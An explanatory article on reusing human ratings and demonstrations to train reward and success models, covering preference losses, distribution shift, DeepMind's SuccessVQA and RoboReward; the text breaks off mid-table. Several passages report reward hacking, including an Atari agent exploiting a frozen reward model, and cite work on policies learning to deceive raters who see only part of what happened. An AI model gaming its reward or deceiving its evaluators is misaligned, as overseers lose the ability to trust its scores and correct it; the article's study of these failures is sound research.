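# Reusing existing human labels to train reward and success models

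## What reward and success models learn from human labels

To evaluate software agents, human raters at DeepMind watched recordings of them carrying out instructions in a simulated house and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) then used the same labels to train a model to classify recordings as successes or failures.

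Developers reuse human judgments because new ones are slow and expensive to collect. A *label* is a recorded human judgment of a behaviour or output, such as a rating, a vote, a success mark or a choice between two answers. The *policy* is the model or robot controller that developers train or whose behaviour people judge. A *reward model* learns from labels to score outputs or behaviour, and developers use its scores to train or select a policy. A *success model*, also called a success detector, is a reward model that estimates whether, or how far, a policy accomplished a stated task.

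Reward models can estimate quite different things. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted 114 reward models for robots by what their outputs represent. Some estimate whether the task is done, while others estimate how far along it is, which of two attempts is better, or how much time or reward is still to come. A last group combines several of these. A score of 0.8 could therefore be a probability of success or the share of the task completed, depending largely on the labels and on the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

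### Learning from comparisons

Most reward models for language models learn from preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label saying which one people preferred. The model reads the prompt and one response and puts out a single number, r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

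The sigmoid turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1, and a difference of zero into one half. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that people prefer A is about 0.73. If the label agrees, the loss is 0.31. If the label favors B, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the two scores is nearly three times as large. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same results because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Bradley–Terry scores therefore have no fixed zero point, so they can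 be used to rank two answers to a prompt but not to tell whether either is good.

The formula allows for disagreement between raters. If three in four prefer A, the loss is lowest at a score difference of about 1.1, where the predicted probability is 75%. The formula also needs to allow for inconsistency within a single rater. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use memory, brought ten participants back after three days to repeat 75 comparisons with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The sample is small, but this is the rate we would see if participants had an 80% chance of picking a particular response each time (0.8² + 0.2²), which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.4.

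Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that much of the real inconsistency in human labels does not resemble the flips of a weighted coin. Some raters have no opinion and answer only because the task requires one. Others change their choice with the wording of the question or the order of the options, and a reward model may then learn the effect of the wording as if it were a preference. In an analysis of two datasets of human feedback, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as systematic bias, which averaging over more raters of the same sort would not remove. They are concerned about value-laden questions, and accept that comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse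 response probably do reflect stable preferences.

### Learning from success marks

A success mark needs no partner. The success model puts out a probability p that the attempt succeeded, the label y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

When the model predicts a success probability p of 0.9, its cross-entropy loss is 0.11 if the attempt succeeded and 2.30 if it failed. Because confident mistakes add so much loss, the model learns to predict less extreme probabilities where the labels are mixed. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, which is meaningful only relative to other scores, p can be read on its own as an estimated probability of success.

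Existing labels are not always in the form that a loss requires, and converting them can discard information. For example, when people have rated answers from 1 to 5, the most common practice is to keep only which of two answers was rated higher, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A pair rated 5 and 2 then counts the same as a pair rated 4 and 3. For Llama 2, Meta preserved the size of the gap by adding a term to the loss that required the reward model's scores to differ more when the ratings differed more. Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns from it.

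Success marks can also make plain accuracy misleading, because failures often far outnumber successes or the reverse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts succeeded. A model that always answers "no" is right about the 900 failures, so its accuracy is 90%. A second model recognises 80 of the 100 successes and 810 of the 900 failures, so its accuracy is 89%, which is lower even though the first model never recognises a success. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracy on true successes and the accuracy on true failures. The first model's balanced accuracy is 50% (the average of 0% and 100%), the same as guessing, and the second model's is 85% (the average of 80% and 90%).

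*TOPReward* (2026) computes a usable success score from the probabilities that a general vision-language model assigns to words, without training the model on success labels. On 279 robot attempts, the larger of two such models had a 96.5% chance of scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, against 93.0% for Robometer-4B, a reward model with a trained success component. The smaller one reached 93.9%, so part of the lead may come from size. The comparison still required people to label the 279 attempts, and a good ranking does not by itself determine what score should count as a success.

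### What a label depends on

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes preference labels as judgments that people make under particular instructions, in a cultural context and often under time pressure, rather than as properties of the answer or video. Two reasonable raters may therefore disagree. A label depends on who judged, what they saw, what they were asked, and which policy produced the behaviour. A developer who organises a labelling session chooses the tasks, the raters and the question. A developer who reuses labels inherits choices that someone else made for another purpose, and any of the four factors may differ from what the new model needs.

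Raters interpret the same instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable, and that each may be entirely consistent. Asking each of them the same question twice would therefore not reveal the difference. A developer who reuses their labels also adopts whichever interpretation was common in that group.

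People also can't label errors they don't notice. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites an experiment in which people evaluating machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Their labels record how good a summary seemed, which can differ from how good it was. This difference matters more once a policy trains on the labels. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes formally how a policy can learn to deceive raters who see only part of what happened. Trained judge models can also fail to flag missing evidence. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on videos of real robots, and none indicated when the camera view needed for a decisive judgment was missing.

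The effect of the question is easier to isolate, because researchers can keep the material the same and change only the question. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate AI-generated images from a set of 1,000 on how harmful they found each image themselves and how harmful they thought others would find it. The raters consistently expected others to find the images more harmful than they did. Either set of ratings could be labelled "harmfulness", but a model trained on one would differ somewhat from a model trained on the other.

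In one study, changing the screen layout changed the labels noticeably but the models trained on them only a little. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, collected labels for the same 3,000 tweets under five task designs, randomly assigning 917 annotators to the designs. When the questions about hate speech and offensive language shared one screen, 26.8% of the labels said hate speech, compared with 33.5% when annotators went through all their tweets for hate speech first and then for offensive language. The models trained on the five sets of labels had balanced accuracies between 68.1% and 70.4% at detecting hate speech, measured on labels pooled from all five designs. A model did no better on test labels from its own design than on those from the others. Changing the substance of the question can have a much larger effect, as the next part shows.

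Clear instructions help annotators agree, but only up to a point. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which introduces a test set for reward models that handle images and text, reports that the share of yes/no correctness judgments on which all annotators agreed rose from 61% to 75% as the instructions were revised over several pilot rounds. Someone reusing old labels can't revise the instructions the annotators followed.

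The policy is the easiest circumstance to overlook because the label doesn't record it. Raters can only judge behaviour that some policy produced. If the old policy wrote short answers, even careful raters' labels provide little information about long ones.

### Changed inputs and changed questions

Reusing labels can cause errors in two ways, and the remedies have little in common. The model may be used on inputs that differ from the labeled ones, even though the right answer for any given input stays the same. Or the labelers may have answered a different question from the one the model now needs to answer.

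Statisticians call the change in inputs *covariate shift*. It is a form of *distribution shift*, the general term for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and must then do so in cartoons. The labels on the photographs are still correct, and a cartoon cat is still a cat, but the classifier was not trained on cartoons.

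The damage can be worked out in advance if one knows where the model is weak. Suppose that a reward model picks the better answer 90% of the time when answers are short and 60% of the time when they are long. In the old data, 90% of the answers are short, so the developer measures an accuracy of

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%.

In deployment 70% of the answers are long, and the same model achieves

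0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%.

The mixture of answers has changed, but the model and people's opinions of each answer have not. The 87% correctly measured performance on the old mixture. A developer could have predicted the 69% from separate accuracy figures for short and long answers, but not from the total alone. Collecting more labels on long answers would help, and giving more weight to the old examples of long answers would also help, within limits.

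When the question changes (*concept shift*), the same input may have a different right answer. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a news article that is local news for one newspaper and world news for another. Reweighting old examples does not help with this kind of shift. If the old and new questions have the same answer for only 80% of inputs, a model that reproduces the old labels perfectly will be right 80% of the time, and training it on more old labels will only make it more confident in its wrong answers on the other 20%. It will also score perfectly on any test set made from the old labels. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest kind of shift and says the trainer has to tell the model that the relation between inputs and answers has changed, possibly through new labelled examples.

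Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which many developers have used, shows how innocently this can come about. For the harmlessness part, crowdworkers saw two replies and chose the less harmful one. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audited the chosen replies by a stricter standard, counting a reply as acceptable only if the model refused to engage with a user who was trying to draw out something harmful. Just 11.8% of them passed. Many of the others were harmful replies that had won because the alternative was worse. The crowdworkers had made no mistake. Their labels answer "which of these is less harmful?", and anyone who takes a chosen reply as an example of a harmless one has swapped in a question that nobody asked them. (An auditor who did not insist on refusal would of course have passed more.)

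*BeaverTails* (2023), another safety dataset, contains separate human rankings of the same responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. The two rankings can differ, and a developer who reuses the data can at least tell which quality the raters were judging in each.

The two problems often occur together and can be hard to tell apart. Kern and colleagues observe that if each tweet has one true label, the differences between the labels from their five designs are noise, but if all five sets of labels are equally valid, the researchers changed the concept by rearranging the screens. A partial test is to ask new raters the new question about a sample of the old items. If their answers match the old labels, any remaining problem is probably in the inputs.

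### Why training a policy creates new inputs

A reward model that only ranks finished answers at least faces inputs that come from elsewhere. Once a policy trains against it, the inputs begin to depend on the reward model itself. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an update to the policy's parameters makes well-scored responses more likely and poorly scored ones less likely. The cycle repeats over thousands of batches or more. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, so that the policy maximises the average of

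r(response) − β × (divergence from the starting model),

where the divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved and β sets the price of moving them. The penalty slows the drift without stopping it, since a policy that stayed where it began would have learned nothing.

Suppose the reward model in the example above slightly overrates long answers because it has seen few of them. A policy trained on its scores will learn to write long answers. Their share could climb from 10% to 70% with no change in what users ask, and the reward model's accuracy would fall from 87% to 69%. The real drop may well be larger, because the policy won't sample long answers evenly. Training favors the ones that the reward model overrates most. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a policy raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward model instead of doing what people want.

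*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why even a large number of labels on an old policy's responses may not make a reward model accurate for a later policy. A reward model can only approximate human judgment, and training finds the approximation that fits best on the old policy's responses. The later policy produces different responses, for which a different approximation would generally fit better. Even unlimited labels on the old responses would only bring the model closer to the best fit for the old policy. If the model could represent human judgment exactly, the same parameters would be best for both policies, but nobody expects that of a real reward model.

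*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an Atari result in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward model's estimate of the agent's performance kept rising while the actual game score plummeted. With fresh feedback during training, people could have spotted that the agent was exploiting the reward model and corrected the model. An archive of old labels can't provide this correction, because it contains no judgments of new behavior that the policy develops.

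Leike and colleagues proposed using the large stock of existing video and prose for reward modelling. This material holds a great deal of information about human intentions but mostly lacks the annotations needed to use it directly as reward labels. They suggested either learning from it without labels or paying people to annotate it, and estimated that annotating every film over 40 minutes long on the Internet Movie Database would cost about $50 million. Ratings from an agent evaluation already contain the human judgments that most of this material lacks. Their chart of problems and remedies lists existing data as a remedy only for a shortage of feedback. For shifted inputs and reward hacking, it lists feedback that people give while the policy is training.

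## Agent evaluation ratings used to train success models

Du and colleagues reused ratings from the Standardised Test Suite, which DeepMind built to compare agents in its simulated house, the Playhouse. A success model has to make nearly the same judgment as the raters did, so this was close to the best case for reusing ratings. The study dates from 2023, and current models have long surpassed the one it used, but it is still useful because the researchers separately measured the effects of changing the agents, the tasks and the camera.

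### How DeepMind collected the ratings

In the Playhouse, one player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and another, the solver, responds. The most direct way to evaluate an agent is to have it play solver with a live human setter. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja et al., 2022) explains that this was slow, since each agent went through about 2,200 five-minute episodes, or some 180 hours. Setters also tended to give easier instructions to weaker agents, which made the scores hard to compare.

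The test suite replaced live play with replayed scenarios. The team searched a month of recorded play between humans and picked ten scenarios in each of 16 categories, such as lifting objects or answering questions about them. For each scenario, the simulator replays the recording up to a chosen moment and forces the agent to repeat the human solver's original actions. The agent then acts by itself for a fixed time. With ten attempts per scenario, each agent produces 1,600 recordings. Raters skim each one and place a single marker at the first success or failure.

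Evaluating an agent this way took less than a sixth of the human hours of live evaluation and ranked agents in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.81). Tasks that researchers scripted, with the conditions for success written in code, reached a correlation of only 0.64. DeepMind evaluated more than 500 agents with the suite, which produced a large archive of success marks. Abramson and colleagues were already exploring models that predict these marks, to reduce the raters' work.

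The raters' balanced accuracy was close to 90% on reference recordings with known answers. The team also reviewed 100 attempts by human players that raters had marked as failures. In 59 of them the player was at fault, most often for not attempting the task at all. Another 11 were marking mistakes, 15 came from very strict raters, and 15 came from ambiguities such as whether an object was pink. Strict raters would reject a row of potted plants if the pots lay on their sides, or fail a solver for typing something unnecessary in the chat, and a model trained on these ratings is trained on those strict judgments too.

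### From marks to training examples

Du and colleagues called their method SuccessVQA, after *visual question answering*, which means answering a written question about an image or video. As an example of the conversion, suppose an agent had to place a cactus to the left of a sofa and five people rated the recording. Three marked a success, at frames 480, 500 and 700, and two marked a failure.

The attempt counts as a success by majority vote. The point of success is frame 500, the median of the three marked frames, so the rater who reacted late doesn't affect it. Every later frame also counts as successful unless the agent undoes the task.

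The recording is 30 frames per second. The researchers cut it into consecutive clips of 211 frames and kept one frame per second, which leaves 8 frames per clip. They chose that length because Flamingo, the DeepMind vision-language model they were going to train, had already been trained on 8-frame clips. Each clip is paired with the question "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" The answer is "yes" if the clip ends in successful frames and "no" otherwise. Frame 500 falls in the third clip, so the answer is "no" for the first two clips and "yes" for the rest.

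The conversion loses some of what the raters recorded. A three-to-two vote produces the same training examples as a unanimous one, and the conversion doesn't use the record of when raters marked a failure. A clip from well after the marked moment can also be labeled "yes", though the agent may have turned away from the sofa by then.

The researchers fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter version of Flamingo on these examples, updating the layers that process images and connect them to text but not the language layers. To judge an episode, the model answers the question for each clip, and the episode counts as a success if any answer is "yes". This rule suits tasks such as touching a candle with a pillow, where success may leave no trace in the final frame. But each extra clip from a failed attempt adds another chance of a wrong "yes". The training recordings averaged 2.6 clips each. If the model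 wrongly answered "yes" on 5% of clips from failed attempts, and the errors were independent, a failed attempt with three clips would be judged a success 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³).

### New agents and new tasks

The training set contained 546,887 recordings, or about 1.4 million clips, from the test suite and from human play between September 2021 and April 2022. It covered only tasks that involve moving around and handling things. For comparison, the researchers trained a detector that DeepMind had purpose-built for the test suite, which takes in 32 frames from the whole episode at once. They then measured episode-level balanced accuracy on three sets of recordings:

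| Test recordings | Purpose-built detector | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out episodes, from the same agents and tasks as in training | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| New agents, familiar tasks | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| New agents, new tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |

Human raters reach about 88%, because they disagree with one another. Flamingo without fine-tuning scored 50% on all three sets.

New agents did no visible harm. The likeliest reason is that the instruction determines what counts as success, and these instructions were familiar. A pillow touching a candle looks much the same whichever agent is holding the pillow. The new agents were probably not very new, either. Most DeepMind agents of the period were variants of one design that had learned from recordings of people in the same house, and the training set already contained attempts by many of them. Nor had any of them trained against the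 success model, so they had no reason to behave in ways that exploited its errors. (Both detectors actually scored higher on the new agents than on held-out episodes from the old ones. Du and colleagues don't explain this, and the new recordings may simply have been easier to judge.)

The new tasks had instructions unlike those in training. One asked for four pointy objects in a square, when the training tasks had included only shapes such as arcs and triangles. Another told the agent to hit a candle with a pillow, and no training instruction had used the word "hit". Strictly speaking, this is still a shift in inputs, since a rater would give the same verdict as before on the same recording and instruction. But the instruction determines which details of the video matter, and half a million labels on other tasks don't show how crooked a square can be and still count.

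The purpose-built detector had learned its representation of words from the Playhouse data alone, so it had almost no information about a new word, and its score fell to chance. Flamingo contained a language model trained on a vast amount of other text. Du and colleagues credit this for its lead of more than nine points, which seems right, but the lead is easy to overrate. Given 100 successes and 100 failures on new tasks, the fine-tuned Flamingo would judge about 119 correctly, compared with 100 for random guessing and about 176 for a human rater.

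The old ratings are therefore more useful for scoring new agents on the existing scenarios, as Abramson and colleagues planned to do, than for teaching agents tasks that nobody has rated. On the existing scenarios, a model trained on the ratings comes within about three points of a human rater's accuracy, though that accuracy could fall as agents improve, because the remaining failures tend to be harder to see. On unrated tasks, the reward it provides is only a little better than noise.

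### A new camera and a cluttered basket

The household tests did not vary the house's appearance. To study visual changes, Du and colleagues used a real robot arm that inserted small, medium and large gears in a basket or removed them. Human operators had recorded 101,789 demonstrations, and annotators had reviewed each one six times, once per task, marking the frames in which the task was done. The annotators made these labels to serve as rewards, so the experiment tests a shift in inputs but not the reuse of labels for a new purpose.

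The researchers fine-tuned a single Flamingo model on all six tasks and compared it with the robotics team's own detectors, which used a separate image classifier for each task. An episode counted as a success only if it began with the task undone and ended with it done. With the original camera, the team's detectors had balanced accuracies between 97% and 99%. Flamingo reached 94% to 96% on inserting gears but only 82% to 87% on removing them, perhaps because the training data had five times as many insertions as removals. These figures overstate the accuracy of both methods because the test set included all the training episodes.

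The robotics team's detector for inserting the large gear fell from 99.1% to 50.9% accuracy when the camera was at the back of the basket, and two of its other detectors dropped below 54%. Flamingo lost between about 5 and 8 points on each task and was more accurate on five of the six. When the researchers put two pegs and a board in the basket as distractions, the specialised detectors lost between 4 and 27 points, and Flamingo lost at most 4.5. The specialised detectors were still 8 to 11 points more accurate than Flamingo on removing gears, because they had started much higher, though they dropped further.

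Flamingo also needed fewer labels for some tasks. When the researchers cut the training data to 100–200 episodes per task, Flamingo's accuracy on inserting the medium gear fell by 9 points, to 85.3%, while the specialised detector's fell by 28, to 70.2%. For removing gears, the specialised detectors were again better, even with the small dataset.

Du and colleagues also trained policies to imitate only the human demonstrations that Flamingo classified as successes. These policies completed their tasks in 55% to 75% of attempts, with 20 attempts per task. In a harder setting, where other gears might already be in place, a policy for inserting the large gear succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts when trained on Flamingo's labels and 33 of 100 when trained on the specialised detector's. With so few attempts, a three-point gap could easily be due to chance, and the researchers present the result as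 only a proof of concept.

This is an undemanding test of a reward model because the policies imitated demonstrations that people had already recorded. An error by the model could let a bad demonstration through, but the policies could not learn reward hacking. The researchers called for a closer study of false positives and false negatives before anyone used such a model as a reward.

### Object changes as a stand-in for success

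The last experiment used labels that mark when a person changes the state of an object, for instance by pulling a plant out of the ground. Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (2021) wanted models to recognise such changes, and did not collect the labels to judge success. The labels are part of *Ego4D*, a collection of 3,670 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, which 931 people wore during activities such as cooking, gardening and carpentry. For each change, annotators marked a frame before it, a frame after it, and the "point of no return", the moment when the change begins.

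Du and colleagues treated the point of no return as the point of success. They used Flamingo to turn the annotators' descriptions into questions, so that "The person is scooping the ice cream" became "Did the person successfully scoop the ice cream?" They used clips containing the point of no return as "yes" examples and frames from before the change, which often show the person starting the action, as "no" examples.

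After fine-tuning, the model had a balanced accuracy of 99% on its training clips and 62% on clips from unseen videos. Without fine-tuning, it scored 50%, or 52% with four worked examples in the prompt. The fall from 99% to 62% shows that the model had largely memorised its training videos. The changed question can't explain the fall, because the researchers converted the training and test labels in the same way.

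The experiment doesn't measure how much harm changing the question does, and there are two reasons to think the harm is substantial. First, a person can begin a change without going on to complete the task. Someone who has started to saw a plank may still cut it in the wrong place. Second, the "no" clips show people a few seconds before the change begins, rather than failed attempts, so a model could score 100% on this test without being able to recognise failure.

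*Transparent and Coherent Procedural Mistake Detection* (Storks, Bar-Yossef and colleagues, 2024) reused the same marks with two changes. It took the frame after the change as the success, which is closer to what "successfully" means. It also added more kinds of mistakes by pairing an instruction with a frame from a different video, showing a different action, a different object, or both. For example, an instruction to fold a cloth might be paired with a frame of someone wringing one out. Vision-language models of the time performed poorly on the resulting test without further training or guidance. The added mistakes make the negatives more varied, but each still shows someone competently doing something else.

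More recently, researchers have found ways to do without such training labels. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection* (2026) describes a system in which an existing video-language model, given only a description of the task, divides the video into steps, detects mistakes and explains each one.

### What the replayed scenarios leave out

The household marks also don't cover exchanges between the agent and the human setter. In every scenario the setter does nothing once the agent takes over, because there is no live player and the original setter's actions would no longer make sense. The agent can't ask which candle the setter meant or hand the setter an object. Abramson and colleagues considered splitting conversations into single turns, each with its own scenario, but doubted that this would be realistic, because each scenario would start from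 a point that a human solver had reached and that an agent acting freely might never reach.

In live use, people also correct themselves and change their minds, so what counts as success can shift during an episode, but SuccessVQA's question names one fixed task. Du and colleagues used only movement and handling tasks, so their model didn't learn to judge whether an agent's spoken answer was right, although answering questions is half of what a solver does in the Playhouse. The correlation of 0.81 between the raters' marks and live evaluation suggests that the marks are a good way to rank agents, but a model that imitates the raters adds errors that this figure doesn't include.

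Another DeepMind experiment in the same house illustrates the risk of training on too narrow a set of tasks. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) trained some agents on six scripted tasks with rewards written in code. Although those rewards were exactly right for the six tasks, human raters scored the agents poorly on 162 scenarios drawn from episodes in which people had tried to challenge an agent. Agents trained first to imitate people and then on human feedback did significantly better than agents trained only to imitate.

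### What later success models need from old ratings

Before the end of 2023, another DeepMind group was training agents in the Playhouse with no human success marks at all. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, used CLIP, a type of model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. They compared the agent's current view with its goal and with a sample of other goals:

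p(goal) = exp(s(view, goal) / τ) / Σ exp(s(view, g) / τ)

Here s is the match between view and text, the sum runs over the goal and the alternatives, and τ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. The agent receives a reward of 1 when p passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. As agents learned to earn this reward, their true success rate rose too, and larger CLIP models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, produced better agents. Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking during their training runs. But their goals were simple, such as finding an object, lifting it, or putting it next to another one. A single image can usually show whether the agent has done one of these things, but not whether it has hit a candle with a pillow.

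*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a later DeepMind agent for video games. Its developers planned from the start to use the success marks and side-by-side comparisons they collected both to evaluate agents and to calibrate reward models. The reward model is Gemini, Google's general model, which uses a written rubric to score a recording from 0 to 100. The developers adjusted the rubric until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings. They didn't need half a million labels because they were adjusting a rubric rather than training a model to recognize success.

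With this reward model, the agent practised in ASKA, a game it hadn't been trained on before. It passed the success threshold on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks at first, and on all of them by the end. The same reward model supplied both the training signal and these scores, so the scores alone don't rule out reward hacking. A second run provides better evidence, because people directed the agent through the game by hand afterwards. The trained agent got much further than the original version and built a shelter within an hour.

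For robots, fine-tuning on success labels no longer brings the broad gains it did in 2023. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, including two whose labels came from policy evaluations. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 77%. All five models built specifically to detect failures scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest, and fine-tuning had left them worse on this test than the models they started from. When success depended on whether small parts had made contact, no model exceeded 60%. The models also tended to classify ambiguous footage as success, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a reward because a policy can learn to produce ambiguous footage.

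In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a success model by fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on 52,598 robot episodes. These included 1,388 already rated for ArmnetBench, a benchmark in which operators score policies' attempts on the spot. On 268 other ArmnetBench attempts, fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy from 88.1% to 95.2%. Of these, 80 involved tasks missing from the robot training data. On those 80, fine-tuning raised accuracy by only about one point, to 92.5%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% without fine-tuning and with fewer images. Fine-tuning did not improve accuracy on 459 attempts from other labs and robots, where the fine-tuned model scored 78.2% and the original 79.4%.

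In the Playhouse, fine-tuning took Flamingo from guessing to nearly human accuracy on familiar tasks. By contrast, Chen's model could already judge most attempts before fine-tuning, so the labels mainly taught it the details of one benchmark. A developer with saved evaluation ratings would now do well to test a general model on them first, and to fine-tune only if the robot, cameras and tasks will stay much the same.

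## Robot demonstrations and trial scores used to train reward models

SuccessVQA learned to judge tasks in one simulated house from ratings of agents in that house. A general reward model for robots needs labels from many robots, rooms and camera positions, and no single evaluation covers them all. To get this variety, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, combined a very large existing collection of unscored demonstrations with a smaller existing set of trials that people had scored to compare policies. They trained two reward models on the combined data, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model takes a recording of a whole attempt and the instruction, and outputs a score from 1 to 5.

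### Two collections made for other purposes

The demonstrations come from *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), which pools more than a million recordings of 22 types of robot. Researchers made most of them to teach robots by imitation, where a policy learns to reproduce an expert's movements in response to an instruction. Imitation doesn't require scores. Lee and colleagues reasoned that every demonstration is by definition a successful example of its task, so they gave each one the top score of 5. They took at most 1,200 recordings from each dataset because many of the datasets repeat a single scene.

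Nobody checked each recording before it received a 5. The assumption is probably right most of the time, but people sometimes fail at their tasks, as the human players in the Playhouse did.

The scored trials come from *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), a project in which evaluators at seven universities test policies in pairs on the same model of robot arm. A central server picks the two policies at random, and the evaluator doesn't know which they are. The evaluator arranges some objects, writes an instruction, and runs both policies from nearly the same starting position. The evaluator then gives each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, picks the better attempt, and explains the choice in writing. RoboArena ranks the policies from these choices. Lee and colleagues used the progress scores, which they converted to the scale from 1 to 5.

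The two scales measure slightly different things. Under RoboArena's instructions, evaluators give a score proportional to the most progress the policy made at any point. Scores under the RoboReward rubric depend only on the final state. A 1 means no relevant change, 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and 5 means everything is right. If a robot puts a cup on a plate and then knocks it to the floor, an evaluator following RoboArena's instructions could give close to 100, which converts to a 5, but the correct score under the rubric is a 1 or a 2. Such reversals are probably uncommon, but a reward model trained on them learns to overlook these accidents.

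### Why a collection of successes cannot teach failure

If every label is 5, a model that ignores the video and always answers 5 makes no errors in training. Training therefore doesn't favor a model that checks whether the drawer is open, even with a million more successes. Measuring the model's uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *Position* that false positives are failures the model accepts, so a developer who has only successes can hardly estimate how often they happen.

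Adding the RoboArena trials helps because many of them are real failures, but they all come from one robot platform. A model can fit the combined data by evaluating performance only on that platform and predicting 5 for everything else.

Tian and colleagues used RoboArena's scores to test three other reward models that were trained on little or no data from real robot failures. One was trained on demonstrations and altered copies of them, one was GPT-5 with a prompt, and one was trained on progress labels generated by rules. For picking up and placing objects, the models put 72% to 77% of pairs of attempts in the same order as the human evaluators. For using tools, the figure was 52% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. In one video, a robot poured some nuts outside the plate, and two of the models kept raising their scores as the nuts spilled.

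The same study also reused RoboArena's labels by putting them in GPT-5's prompt. Written summaries of common failures made little difference. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment scores for those videos improved it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. GPT-5 had produced these scores, and the researchers kept the versions that agreed with a human preference. The researchers tested the model on the same tasks the examples came from, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks.

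### Failures made from successful videos

Lee and colleagues made their extra failure examples without filming anything, by taking a successful video and changing either the instruction or the point where the video ended.

In one example of a changed instruction, a robot places a pepper in a pot on the stove. If the instruction had been to put the pepper on the shelf, the same video would show partial progress, because the robot did move the pepper. If the instruction had been to clean the pot, it would show no success. GPT-5 mini writes a description of the video from one frame per second and plans a different kind of failure for each score from 1 to 4. A small language model, Qwen3, turns each plan into an instruction. GPT-5 mini then checks the instructions against the video and the rubric, and the pipeline regenerates any inconsistent sets.

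The researchers cut each video at several fixed fractions of its length and kept the original instruction. If the pepper video stops while the gripper is still carrying the pepper towards the pot, the robot has made some progress but hasn't finished. GPT-5 mini again checked whether the proposed scores matched the rubric.

The training data therefore contain scores from three kinds of source:

| Recording | Instruction | Score | Source of the score |
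|---|---|---|---|
| RoboArena trial | Original | 1–5 | Human evaluator, converted from 0–100 |
| Whole demonstration | Original | 5 | Assumed |
| Whole demonstration | Changed | 1–4 | Machine-made |
| Shortened demonstration | Original | 1–4 | Machine-made |

Of the 45,072 training examples, 7,337 come from RoboArena and have scores given by people. The rest, about five in six, have machine-made scores. Lee and colleagues accept that some of these are wrong. They rely on the strict filter to remove most of the errors and on the RoboArena trials to keep the remaining scores consistent with human judgment.

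A reward model trained on correct machine-made scores may still learn something narrower than the developer wants. Liang, Lin and colleagues observe in their survey of robotic reward models that shortened videos teach a model to give partial credit to unfinished attempts, and that changed instructions teach it to check which task the robot is doing. But when a real robot puts the cup in the wrong place, the instruction stays the same and one detail of the scene is different. The training videos also show competent behaviour, as the mismatched Ego4D clips do, so they include no slipping grip or toppled bowl unless the original demonstrator made that mistake.

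### What the made-up failures added

Lee and colleagues measure accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct scores. A model that is always one point off has an error of 1. On a test where all five scores are equally common, a model that always answered 5 would have an error of 2.

Their test set, RoboRewardBench, contains 2,831 recordings in 23 groups, one for each source dataset. The overall error is the average of the 23 group errors. RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the recordings but counts as only one group, so it makes up about 4% of the overall figure. To see what each kind of data contributed, the researchers retrained the 4-billion-parameter model without some of it:

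| Version of the 4B model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
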